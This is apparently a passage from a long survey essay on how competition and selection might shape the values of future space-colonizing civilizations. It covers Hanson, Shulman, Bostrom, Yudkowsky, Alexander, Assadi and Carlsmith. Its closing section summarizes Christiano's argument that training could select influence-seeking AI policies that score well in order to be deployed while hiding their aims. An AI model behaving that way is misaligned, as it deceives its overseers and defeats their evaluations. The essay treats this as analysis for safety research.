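Small accidents of timing and distance eventually make most lineages drop back from the front. The colonized region keeps growing, so most of it ends up far behind the front, and what happens there matters more for the fate of human values than what happens at the front.

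Hanson assumed in 1998 that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and try to catch up. Most of the good oases near them are already occupied, so they accept worse ones, stay longer, and spend more on finding out which are still free. But they leave an oasis once it can no longer support the slowest growth they are willing to accept. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

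Hanson's model might explain why the sky looks empty even if a wave of alien colonists once came through. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light, and Hanson suggested that collecting the rest might take too long to be worth a racing colonist's time. Astronomers could test the model by looking for a wall of fresh colonization activity at some distance and, nearby, a shortage of whatever supports rapid growth, and perhaps debris from mines, launchers and failed seeds. Hanson wrote that nobody had yet looked carefully enough to find these things or rule them out. As he acknowledged, the sky would also look empty if such waves hardly ever start, so its emptiness is weak evidence for the model.

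He thought the most serious omission was a slower second wave of colonists with different preferences, who could live on what the first wave left. If both waves start from the same place and the second moves at 79% of the speed of the first, it reaches about half the volume that the first does. Selection could therefore determine the values of colonists at the front without determining those of most colonists.

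### The 2008 version

Ten years later Hanson described the same race without equations in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter on how some of our descendants might live in a million years. He expected frontier life to be as hard as that of most wild animals, or of people living at subsistence in the past. Colonists would put few resources into luxuries if those resources could go into growth or travel, and would not care what state they left an oasis in. They would accept that most of their seeds fail. Those who had fallen behind would prefer a gamble between going much faster and much slower to a safe middle speed, because only an unlikely success could return them to the front. Hanson thought that such colonists could still find value and happiness in their lives, much as he thought most ems would be glad to exist.

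The chapter changes the account of the regions behind the front. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally spends a tiny share of its resources on colonists who give up the race and settle at oases that have already fallen far behind, because competition selects against this only weakly. Hanson also assumed that even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources to defend than to conquer. A few settlers could then hold their oasis indefinitely and spread to deserted ones nearby, so regions he had earlier pictured as nearly empty would fill up. Their character would depend on which kinds of settlers the racers happened to leave, which Hanson called "somewhat arbitrary".

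In the same chapter, Hanson considered when it would become too late to prevent the race. He argued that while the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, richer and better equipped pursuers can overtake anyone who leaves early. As growth slows, this threat fades, because technology no longer favors latecomers and messages and weapons sent from home have ever farther to travel. Once enough colonists with sufficiently varied values are moving away fast enough, no one at home can use rewards or threats to control what happens at the frontier.

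This is discouraging in light of the 1998 result. Colonists gain most by leaving when growth at home slows, which is also when it becomes hard to punish them for leaving, so any agreement would have to be in force before then. At the extreme, Hanson imagined a central government that lasts a million years, with every colonist working to suppress new values in neighbors, descendants and their own future selves. This is a demanding form of the singleton that Bostrom had proposed as a remedy in 2004.

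Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, and said that he was neither praising such a future nor warning against it. He wrote that the analysis depends on colonists' personalities varying enough, on those personalities staying stable enough from one generation to the next, and on there being enough generations. Later critics have focused on the stability of personalities, the number of generations, and the drawbacks of speed.

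### Racing first and enjoying later

In 2012 Shulman replied to Hanson by imagining two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts are bound to take nearly everything, there is little point in trying to prevent waste. But if the two split the reachable universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

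Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start producing happy lives. Their probes would have to carry instructions to do so, but any self-copying probe already needs an AI to run it, along with astronomical and technical data that might fill many exabytes. The extra instructions might add a billionth to that. Since fuel, shielding and machinery could weigh far more than the data, Shulman guessed that the probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed. At that rate, after the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days at light speed. Differences in the spacing of stars, or a few unlucky collisions, would affect the outcome more.

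*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes a probe that can be used to check this guess. The probe is a self-copying machine with a mass of 30 grams, in which the AI's data and blueprints need not take up much more than a few grams. If the data weigh 3 grams and the instructions about values add a billionth to that, the machine's mass rises by one part in ten billion. With a fixed launch energy and a speed of 99% of light speed, the extra mass slows it by about two parts in a trillion. A lineage that travels in hops of 60 light-years, as in the worked example, would still be less than one hop behind after 10 billion light-years if it were slower by fewer than six parts in a billion. Shulman's figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand without affecting his conclusion.

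If colonists could travel without limit, even a speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be fatal to the Eudaimonians. After a trillion trillion light-years they would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and the more distant ones recede faster. Only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable, so selection can act only over a limited distance.

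Shulman also thought that a probe's values would be much more stable than an animal's genes. Computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude less likely than in life on Earth. In the Price equation, the tiny payload makes the covariance between good values and success almost zero, and error correction makes the transmission term almost zero too. If both are close to zero, the mix of values at the end of the race is roughly the mix at the start. This outcome is good only if good values are well represented at the start, since error correction would preserve the Locusts' values just as well.

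In the comments, Hanson largely agreed. He accepted that colonists who control much of the initial front can end up controlling much of whatever resources remain unburned. To do so, they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and start using an oasis only once it was too far behind the front to make much difference to the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Hanson also pointed him to the 2008 passage on staying behind, which already allowed for settlers who stop racing.

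Christiano discusses a more general version of Shulman's idea, called strategy-stealing: agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain influence, then use it differently. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* he doubts that colonizing space sooner would make a big difference, because astronomical events take billions of years and our decisions change the schedule by decades. This is plausible for a delay that affects everyone. A delay that affects only one side could set that side back much more, as with the seeds that land 33 years late in the worked example. People who want to think carefully about what to value before they launch might therefore lose space to people who don't.

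How much ground a delayed launch loses depends on whether the later probes are faster. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that for probes near light speed, a speed advantage of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay over a billion light-years. If technology is still improving, waiting can be the better strategy. Once it has stopped improving, as Hanson assumes, delaying launch to reflect means losing ground to earlier probes.

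### A few long jumps

In Hanson's model the front advances in many short hops. With hops of 60 light-years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes more than 1,600 generations, which gives even a small advantage time to spread. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an expansion with hardly any generations. A civilization builds its launchers in one solar system and sends probes directly to every galaxy it can reach. In each galaxy the probe copies itself, and the copies travel to individual stars.

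Armstrong and Sandberg found that about six hours of the sun's output, less than one part in ten trillion of what it will emit in its lifetime, would be enough to start colonizing the entire reachable universe. They considered three ways for a probe to slow down at its destination. A 5-kilogram probe could travel at 99% of light speed with antimatter rockets. Fusion rockets would require 15 tons to travel at 80%, and fission rockets 35 tons to travel at 50%. The slowest probes could reach 116 million galaxies, and the fastest more than 4 billion. None of these technologies exists in the required form, but the estimates leave a wide margin for losses and inefficiency.

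Sandberg points out that this matters for Hanson's argument, because evolutionary pressure has much less effect over a few generations than over many. In two generations, the acquisitive agents in the Price equation example would grow only from 50% to about 55% of the population.

Hanson had seen that his conclusion depends on this. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, and that frequent stops are the fastest way to cover long distances. With the losses in the worked example, he would certainly be right. The number of seeds a colony would have to launch to get one to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, has 250,001 digits. The outcome depends heavily on the risk per light-year, which nobody knows. Sandberg's analysis of dust collisions suggests that the number of probes needed may change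 abruptly with distance. A few well-protected probes are enough up to some distance that depends on the probe and the dust, after which the number needed grows exponentially.

Apart from losses, probes also have a reason to stop on the way, because a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong in which a probe launched at half the speed of light can get about 4 billion light-years away, or 7.5 billion if it stops to refuel every billion years. These stops bring back some generations, but far fewer than in Hanson's model.

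With few generations, the result depends mainly on who launches first and with what. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's actions. The richer group uses its extra resources to send slightly faster probes to every place its rival has chosen, and takes everything. The poorer group's best hope is surprise, either by launching early in secret or by concentrating on a few targets without revealing which.

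A group that starts behind can also win if its rival is careless. In one of Sandberg's examples, the leader sends probes 200 light-years at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other group's probes can reach only 55% and would take 361 years. If that group first expands nearby and uses the resources it collects to launch faster probes, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must collect for at least 7 years to gain enough resources, but no more than 40, or the leader will be too far ahead. As in Hanson's model, growing first and leaving later is faster. But the leader could do the same and keep its lead.

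A rich group of Eudaimonians would take everything from a poor group of Locusts, so none of this favors expansionist values as such. Having few generations weakens the case that selection will gradually replace good values with bad ones, but it makes the distribution of power at launch far more important.

### How much would burn

Shulman and Hanson agreed that patient colonists could get a large share of what remained, but they did not say how much would remain. If the Eudaimonians have to waste as much as the Locusts to keep up with them, keeping up may gain them little.

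Hanson doesn't estimate in either work what fraction of a region's resources the race would consume. The model doesn't require it to be large, although the wildfire metaphor suggests that it would be. If each colony in the worked example used all the light of a sunlike star for its 200 years of growth and then moved on, it would use about two parts in a hundred million of the light the star emits over 10 billion years. The loss would be much greater if colonists could quickly convert the star's mass into energy, or if they left the system unusable.

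Sandberg concludes that powering even a very fast expansion would use a very small part of the available resources. Suppose a civilization makes part of its available mass into probes and converts the rest, with perfect efficiency, into energy to launch them. The probes reach 87% of light speed if half the mass goes into launch energy, 99.5% if 90% does, and 99.995% if 99% does. Using far more energy than this adds almost no speed, while collisions and radiation become more dangerous. The energy can also come from a region that is tiny compared with what the probes will reach. To launch them with about a hundred million times as much energy, a civilization would have to harvest a region whose radius is only 464 times larger.

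He makes two exceptions. Colonists might spend heavily on extra probes to get past a dangerous stretch of space. They might also send more probes as a gamble when both sides already fly as fast as physics allows, hoping that one of them gets there first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. In a standard economic model of contests, this kind of spending can use up much of the prize. If two rivals compete for a galaxy, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending, each does best to spend a quarter of what the galaxy is worth to it, so together they spend half. With ten equal rivals, the total rises to nine-tenths. This assumes that extra probes keep improving the odds even after a side has spent a sizable part of a galaxy on them. That seems unlikely if the first probe to arrive can hold a star with few resources, and more likely if rivals can take stars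 from each other by force.

Defense therefore matters as much as speed. Hanson assumed in 2008 that invaders would use more resources than they gained, though he thought weapons that could destroy distant oases might be practical. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a claimed system, because its owners could turn its matter into energy and scatter it before an invader could use it. If either assumption is wrong, Eudaimonians would have to devote part of their stars to arms as long as Locusts remained nearby.

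Agreements could prevent much of this waste among civilizations that want to use their resources for something, because two groups that would both rather keep their stars than burn them have a common interest in racing more slowly. The Locusts, as Shulman defined them, have no such interest, because a treaty to slow down would take away the only thing they value. The Eudaimonians would have to put more resources into the race than the Locusts do, contain them or stop anyone from creating them. The case for strict control over who may leave the solar system therefore depends on how likely such values are to arise. With few generations and accurate copying, selection is less likely to create them along the way, so somebody would have to send them out, deliberately or by mistake.

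Sandberg expects little waste from speed, but he still thinks an unregulated expansion could do harm. Colonies far enough apart can't enforce rules on one another, so starting with bad rules or none could lead to large losses later. He cites an argument that a civilization could get up to 10^30 times as much out of its resources by waiting until the universe is much colder. If that is right, the main danger is that rivals will use their resources too early for fear of losing them, and the fuel they burn while racing is a minor loss by comparison.

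A more recent essay, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, divides the competition into stages on Earth, in the solar system and among the stars, and its author doubts that the last stage matters much. Unless advanced AI has already decided the contest on Earth, whoever first starts building a swarm of solar collectors around the sun would have a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. The winner's values would then be the ones that spread to the stars, and they would be chosen at a time when, by Hanson's own account, people at home could still stop a group from leaving.

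## Bostrom's 2004 paper on losing what we value, and the case for global coordination

Hanson described where competition might take our descendants but mostly did not judge whether that would be good. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that the outcome could be catastrophic even if intelligent life flourished, because the winners might not be anything we would care about. If competition was leading there, he thought only global coordination could prevent it.

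Bostrom was attacking what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. It holds that because evolution produced consciousness and reason, and culture and technology then brought longer lives and more wealth, we can trust the process to continue to go well. Bostrom replied that past success might have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before observers evolve. All observers would still live on the remaining 0.1%, with a long record of progress behind them, so that record is little evidence of how likely progress was. Even if progress had been nearly inevitable, the conditions that rewarded consciousness might not last, and most of the paper is about this second possibility.

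Bostrom describes possibilities rather than making a forecast. He sees no strong reason to think either that competition leads to disaster by default or that it doesn't. He concludes that if it does, people can avoid the disaster only by taking control of their own evolution.

### Minds in pieces and work without play

In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, uploads gradually outsource parts of their own thinking. Neuroscientists in the scenario have learned to isolate single abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic and buys time on a specialist module. Later it hires a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. Bostrom compares uploads who prefer to keep all their faculties to people who knit their own cardigans,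 and more efficient competitors gradually displace them.

The resulting economy might consist of single modules and vast colonies of modules, with no place for anything like a human mind. Most people don't think that a corporation has feelings beyond those of its members, or that deleting a piece of code harms anyone. A civilization made only of such things could be richer and cleverer than ours yet contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious.

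This scenario assumes that the most efficient grouping of abilities is unlike a human mind and that the new groupings would lack consciousness. Nobody can yet check either premise. Bostrom concedes that the first may be false, since a mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it. He argues only that the human mind may be the best design for human neurons, and that a different design could be better once engineers can copy modules and link them at high bandwidth.

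In the other scenario, workers stay conscious but do nothing for its own sake. Humor, love, games, art, dancing and friendship helped our ancestors reproduce, but in the future the fittest workers might be those who labor without pause at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". These workers resemble Hanson's ems, but Bostrom emphasizes how much their lives would lack. He uses "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing, for agents that keep both consciousness and activities valued for their own sake.

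### Why enjoyment may have been temporary

Most people in rich countries have comfort, leisure and small families, which seems to count against this argument. Bostrom answers, much as Hanson had, that humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium. Anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. He cites a 2001 twin study in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. If technology and society stopped changing, selection would probably favor people who want more children.

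Average income has risen because humans reproduce slowly enough for the economy to outgrow the population, but uploads might double their numbers in days. A government that guaranteed each of them a minimum income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because even at light speed the volume within reach grows only with the cube of time, while a population that copies itself unchecked grows exponentially. Incomes would fall to subsistence, as in Hanson's wage argument.

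Poverty alone needn't eliminate play, though. Animals and poor people have always spent effort on display, and a peacock's tail is a useful signal because only a healthy bird can support one. Bostrom can't rule out that art, jokes or consciousness might survive as hard-to-fake signs of ability, but he doubts it. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more from that than from its poetry. A display can also be expensive without being worth having, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

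### Extinction and a shrinking share

Eudaemonic agents could lose the competition by running out of resources and dying out. They could also survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the total population and wealth shrinks toward zero. Bostrom calls both outcomes disasters. He compares the winners in the second case to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

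Later in the paper, Bostrom qualifies this. Unfeeling robots that own property and trade might take a growing share of the economy and still leave eudaemonic agents with more than they would have had alone. He therefore says the aim should be to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep the total above zero. By that standard, a shrinking share is harmful only if other agents take what eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had, which is most likely in the cosmic commons.

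### Preventing variants, or changing what is fit

Bostrom considers two remedies, the first of which is to stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Random copying errors are the easy part, because an upload could check a copy several times before running it. Designers could also make a self-copying machine "evolution-proof" by encrypting its instructions so that almost any change would destroy the machine.

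But new kinds of agent can arise without copying errors. Uploads might combine modules in ways that have unforeseen effects, enhance their abilities, pick up new ideas or change as they mature. Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which an upload that plans to alter itself first authorizes trusted friends, or its own earlier copy, to undo the change. Shulman later proposed keeping tested saved copies, which would serve a similar purpose. Such measures would make dangerous variants rarer, but eliminating them might require a ban on experimentation. Even a ban would fail if some people would already rather copy themselves than enjoy leisure, and Bostrom is sure that some would.

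The other remedy is to change which traits are profitable. A government could ban outsourcing, but would then lose the work that outsourcing does best. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidize eudaemonic minds. For example, if uploads spend all their income on copies, outsourcers earn $110 each, and those who don't outsource earn $100, then the outsourcers will multiply faster. If the two groups are equally large, a $5 tax on each outsourcer pays for a $5 subsidy to each of the others. Everyone then has $105, and the two groups grow at the same rate.

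A neighboring country without the tax soon consists almost entirely of outsourcers with $110 each. Its population grows 4.8% more per generation, so after 50 generations it will be about ten times larger relative to the taxing country than it was at the start. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton can control evolution, because it has no outside rivals and can keep the tax. When a local power protects eudaemonic life at the expense of productivity, the competition shifts from individuals to countries. The local power might also give up its policy early if it foresees that it will fall behind, so the values could disappear even before selection removes them.

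In the 2004 paper, a singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces. It could leave its members fairly free, since it could intervene later if something went wrong. It could govern distant colonies by giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and it could delay expansion until it could do this reliably. Bostrom (2006) notes in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He had already warned in the 2004 paper that an oppressive one might be permanent.

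### Could the market do it?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that, without a tax, people's own spending would be enough to sustain things they value, such as music or friendship. Agents could fund that spending by investing in efficient, joyless enterprises and using the proceeds for things they enjoy.

Bostrom argues that property rights may fail to protect eudaemonic agents. If non-eudaemonic agents become very powerful, they might rob eudaemonic agents outright or press governments for favorable laws. Because non-eudaemonic agents are more productive, he expects more wealth to move toward them than away from them.

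Eudaemonic lineages may also decline by losing their values, even if no lineage has an advantage in copying. If 1% of them lose their values each century and none regain them, half will have lost them after 69 centuries. To prevent this decline, at least as many lineages must gain these values as lose them.

Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good. A million people might want such life to exist in the far future, but each spends their money on something else, knowing that a single contribution makes almost no difference. This problem can arise even if property is secure and values are stable, and a tax solves it.

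Bostrom then concedes, on the first point, that eudaemonic agents wouldn't necessarily all be on one side if a general war for resources broke out. Coalitions would bargain for support, and advanced minds might be able to prove that their loyalty was permanent, for instance by letting allies scan or alter their motives. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms could then be safe forever, despite being less efficient. In ecology, the less efficient of two species competing for one niche tends to die out, but plants and animals can't make contracts. But he adds that such an alliance would itself be a singleton, and that people could create one without first fighting a war.

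### How much selection would there be?

Bostrom's scenarios assume that selection would be strong enough to matter. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the Price equation to show that there can be almost no selection even where resources are limited and competitors pass on their traits, conditions commonly said to guarantee that selection continues.

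DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters. A gene that gives a 3% advantage can therefore take 768 generations to spread and still remain intact for later genes to build on. Corporations also compete, and sometimes start other corporations, but much of a company's character comes from its executives, who cannot copy themselves. If a company no longer resembles its ancestors after four generations, selection can accumulate at most four generations' worth of change. Bankruptcy removes the worst firms, but people design the complicated features of those that remain.

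Nanodevices, machines built atom by atom, would have the opposite problem. They could copy themselves accurately for thousands of generations, but they would hardly vary if their instructions were encrypted. A robot arm that leaves out an atom might pass the fault on to the arms it builds. In Yudkowsky's example, such a fault cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. If each device contains a billion atoms, a single device and its copies would use up all the matter in the solar system after about 160 doublings. By then, the faster type would have gained on the others by about one part in a million. Once the matter ran out, selection would continue only if devices kept dying and making room for new ones.

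Yudkowsky's conclusion is about what it takes to produce complex adaptations, but selecting among variants that already exist takes much less. A reader made this point in a comment on his essay, using the example of self-copying robots that have a separate circuit to stop them. If one robot loses the circuit, its descendants can overrun everything in a single step of selection. The reader also mentioned Hanson's colonists, who might dominate the frontier even if they were rare at the start.

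Endless work without play needs no complex adaptation, because some people already live for their jobs. The outsourcing scenario does need complicated modules, but engineers would design them, and competition would only determine who uses them. Encryption doesn't prevent either scenario. Bostrom had discussed encryption three years before Yudkowsky, and credits the idea to the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. He thought the danger came from learning, recombination and the original mix of preferences.

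Yudkowsky's objection does more to weaken the claim that selection would reappear among countries. Countries are few, rarely produce new countries and often change their policies. One country can still outgrow another without reproducing, but the gap in the tax example takes 50 generations of unchanged policy to reach tenfold. That is less than a year for uploads that copy themselves weekly, but more than a thousand years for humans, and few policies last that long. Bostrom's case for a singleton is therefore much stronger for a world of fast-copying minds than for the one we live in.

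### *Superintelligence* and *Meditations on Moloch*

Bostrom returned to both scenarios in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that surpass human intelligence. He placed them in a multipolar world, where no single agent takes control after advanced AI arrives. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, humans might live poorly in such a world, and artificial minds might live much like slaves, perhaps after being selected to like it. If those minds have moral standing, their welfare might matter more than that of the relatively few humans. Bostrom also asked whether maximally efficient work would be fun, and called a society of unconscious machines a "Disneyland without children".

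Bostrom also considers whether a singleton might form after a period of competition, through a second leap in technology, the growth of superorganisms or a treaty. If so, competition might end before selection had changed much.

Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, published the same year, made the worry much better known. He took the name of an ancient god from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to stand for outcomes that everyone hates but nobody can stop. One of his fourteen examples is an island of rats who make art. When their numbers outgrow the food supply, a sect that gives up art to forage more loses fewer members each generation, until no rat makes art at all. Other examples include arms races, cancer and fish farms that pollute a shared lake. In each, a competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing something of value. The rest must then do the same or lose, so the thing of value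 disappears without leaving anyone ahead.

Alexander named four restraints that have kept matters from getting that bad: occasional spare resources, the physical limits of bodies, firms' need to please their customers, and people's ability to coordinate. Physical limits mean, for example, that a slave owner who doesn't feed his workers gets little work from them. Alexander feared that technology would weaken the first three restraints. In a post about *Superintelligence*, he argued that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another must strip away love, family, art and hobbies wherever they don't add to output. His remedy was the most ambitious form of Bostrom's singleton, a superintelligent AI called a "Gardener" that would rule the universe according to human values.

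Alexander also discussed the argument that a monarch is free from all competition. Readers objected that real monarchs depend on generals and officials and must compete for their support. Any singleton made up of many agents has the same problem, which is why Bostrom wanted it to regulate competition among its members as well.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, finds the essay too pessimistic because it seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish. It argues that the result could change if people were only 95% selfish. Suppose that a thousand fish farms share the lake, and that a filter costs its owner $30 and saves every farm, including the owner's, $1. An owner who cares only about profit won't buy one. An owner who counts other people's losses at 5% of his own values the filter at about $51 and will buy it. Slight generosity can therefore solve the incentive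 problem, which concerns what a given set of owners would choose. It doesn't solve the selection problem, because if farms grow by reinvesting their profits, those without filters grow faster and the slightly generous owners become rarer.

### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Bostrom said that only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, identifies three conditions that might control it. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether that direction is bad and excludes compromises that the dominant groups might have agreed to.

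Assadi's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. No one could have organized a worldwide vote on whether to adopt farming. Modern societies seem freer to resist competitive pressure, and many countries restrict nuclear power even though this makes them somewhat less competitive. Assadi suggests that this freedom may depend on two temporary conditions, namely wealth far above subsistence and technology that changes too quickly for selection to settle on the practices that suit any one stage.

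A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by forbidding practices that are advantageous but unwanted. No world government has ever existed, but uneven economic growth could produce one. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump might take a country from 15% to 95%. The government would also have to last a very long time, because even a million years is a tiny part of the time that Earth will remain habitable.

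Independent groups could also coordinate without a government over them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, assigned them by lot and each moved to the next place every day, so that everyone got a turn at the best spots and could see who was cheating. Coordination is harder between states, because each side may hide its strength or break its promises. Suppose two countries agree that one would win a war 60% of the time, and divide the disputed territory accordingly. The favored country is now stronger and can demand more. Assadi discusses deposits that a cheating state would forfeit, and robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty.

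Such robots might be untrustworthy too. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a weapon. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if these AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their code only about as well as we understand our brains.

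The third condition is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let them ignore their competitors. For example, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were safe from farmers before ships could reach them. Far in the future, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies.

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

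Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones fail, must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. With 80% confidence in each, the minimum falls to 0.8%. Assadi proposes no figures of his own, but argues that dismissing the danger requires great confidence about the distant future. He adds that the result must be reduced to account for the chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI.

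The bound holds only if competition always decides the future when all three conditions fail. Yudkowsky's objection applies here. Rivals that copy themselves accurately and go through few generations might change very little. Assadi himself notes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost all human work) could preserve a civilization's values by correcting errors and resetting systems that drift. Preserving values wouldn't stop one group from outgrowing another, so competition could still decide the outcome in some of these cases, but not necessarily all.

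Bostrom's definition of a singleton is so broad that strong coordination might count as one. Defensive advantage is the real exception to his claim, because it would let many independent societies keep inefficient customs. It would also avoid the main danger of world government. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Having no rivals would let a singleton protect art and leisure, but it would also help a tyranny survive. Assadi advises caution about promoting a world government and suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising.

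### Can goodness compete?

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes labor from the values that direct it. For example, a parent who hires a guard for a child relies on the guard's labor, but the parent's values determine what the guard protects. Carlsmith thinks human labor will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but human values might still compete if AIs work on people's behalf.

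Bostrom's two scenarios therefore leave a gap. They show how eudaemonic workers could lose their jobs, which isn't enough to show that eudaemonic owners would lose their wealth. Someone who loves music could own a firm run by unconscious modules, reinvest all its profits and enjoy music later, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians race first and live well afterward. Bostrom has to rely on theft, changing values and free-riding to show that such owners would lose.

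Carlsmith also distinguishes two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* conflates. In an arms race, both sides would prefer fewer weapons, so a reliable agreement would help both, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements possible. The other problem arises when good values are themselves a handicap, so their holders can't simply copy their rivals. Alexander's examples include both kinds. Countries would sign an arms treaty they trusted, but a rat that never cared about art gains nothing from an agreement to protect it.

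Shulman's Locusts, who want only to expand, are Carlsmith's clearest example of the second problem, but he lists more ordinary ones. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may have frail humans to protect. The most effective strategy may involve causing suffering, which they won't do. They may use resources to make sure that their successors share their values, while rivals who don't care what their successors want can use those resources elsewhere. Agents who act without much thought may also beat careful ones, even if they would regret their actions on reflection.

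As with the Locusts, rivals who benefit from such a handicap have no reason to agree to remove it. Containing them might mean limits on reproduction, technology or space travel. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. An attempt at wise control could instead produce tyranny or stagnation. It might also fail, because whoever is in control would have to manage selection at many levels at once without forbidding people to learn and change.

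Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Carlsmith points out that Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any sufficiently capable mind that models itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of experience. Bostrom's uninhabited society would then be less likely, though his world of joyless work would remain possible. Carlsmith has less hope for love, since agents who cooperate with useful partners needn't be kind to the weak. He concludes that a Locust world might be tolerable, perhaps a mix of good and bad, as nature is today, but that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition.

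A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter still wanted serious precautions unless defenders have a strong enough advantage in space. This exception relates to Assadi's third condition.

A ban on creating Locusts might not be enough. In Carlsmith's account, an agent that at first wants power or growth only as a means may gain a small competitive advantage if it starts to value it for its own sake. Selection could favor each such step, so a population might come to resemble Locusts even if nobody set out to make one.

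## Influence-seeking systems and processes without a culprit, 2019 to 2025

A population drifts toward Locusts only if something keeps the agents that take each small step. Machine learning might do this by itself, because training tries out variants of a system and keeps those that perform best. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that such a search could find and keep influence-seeking systems even though nobody was looking for them. He thought this was a more realistic picture of failure than a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

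The first half of Christiano's essay is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected machine learning to make us far better at the first kind of task than at the second. Companies would raise their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would notice and improve the measures until that work also became so complicated that they had to automate it. Human reasoning would gradually lose its power to steer society, even if no AI wanted power, as some do in the essay's second half.

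### Selection during training

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Training makes many small changes to a policy and keeps those that raise its score. Christiano expects this to lead eventually to policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behavior to reach goals. Some of these policies might be influence-seeking, his term for a pattern of behavior that tends to preserve and expand its own influence. His examples outside AI are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

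Developers deploy policies that score well. An influence-seeking policy that understands this will try to score well, and its score won't distinguish it from a policy that aims only to do the task.

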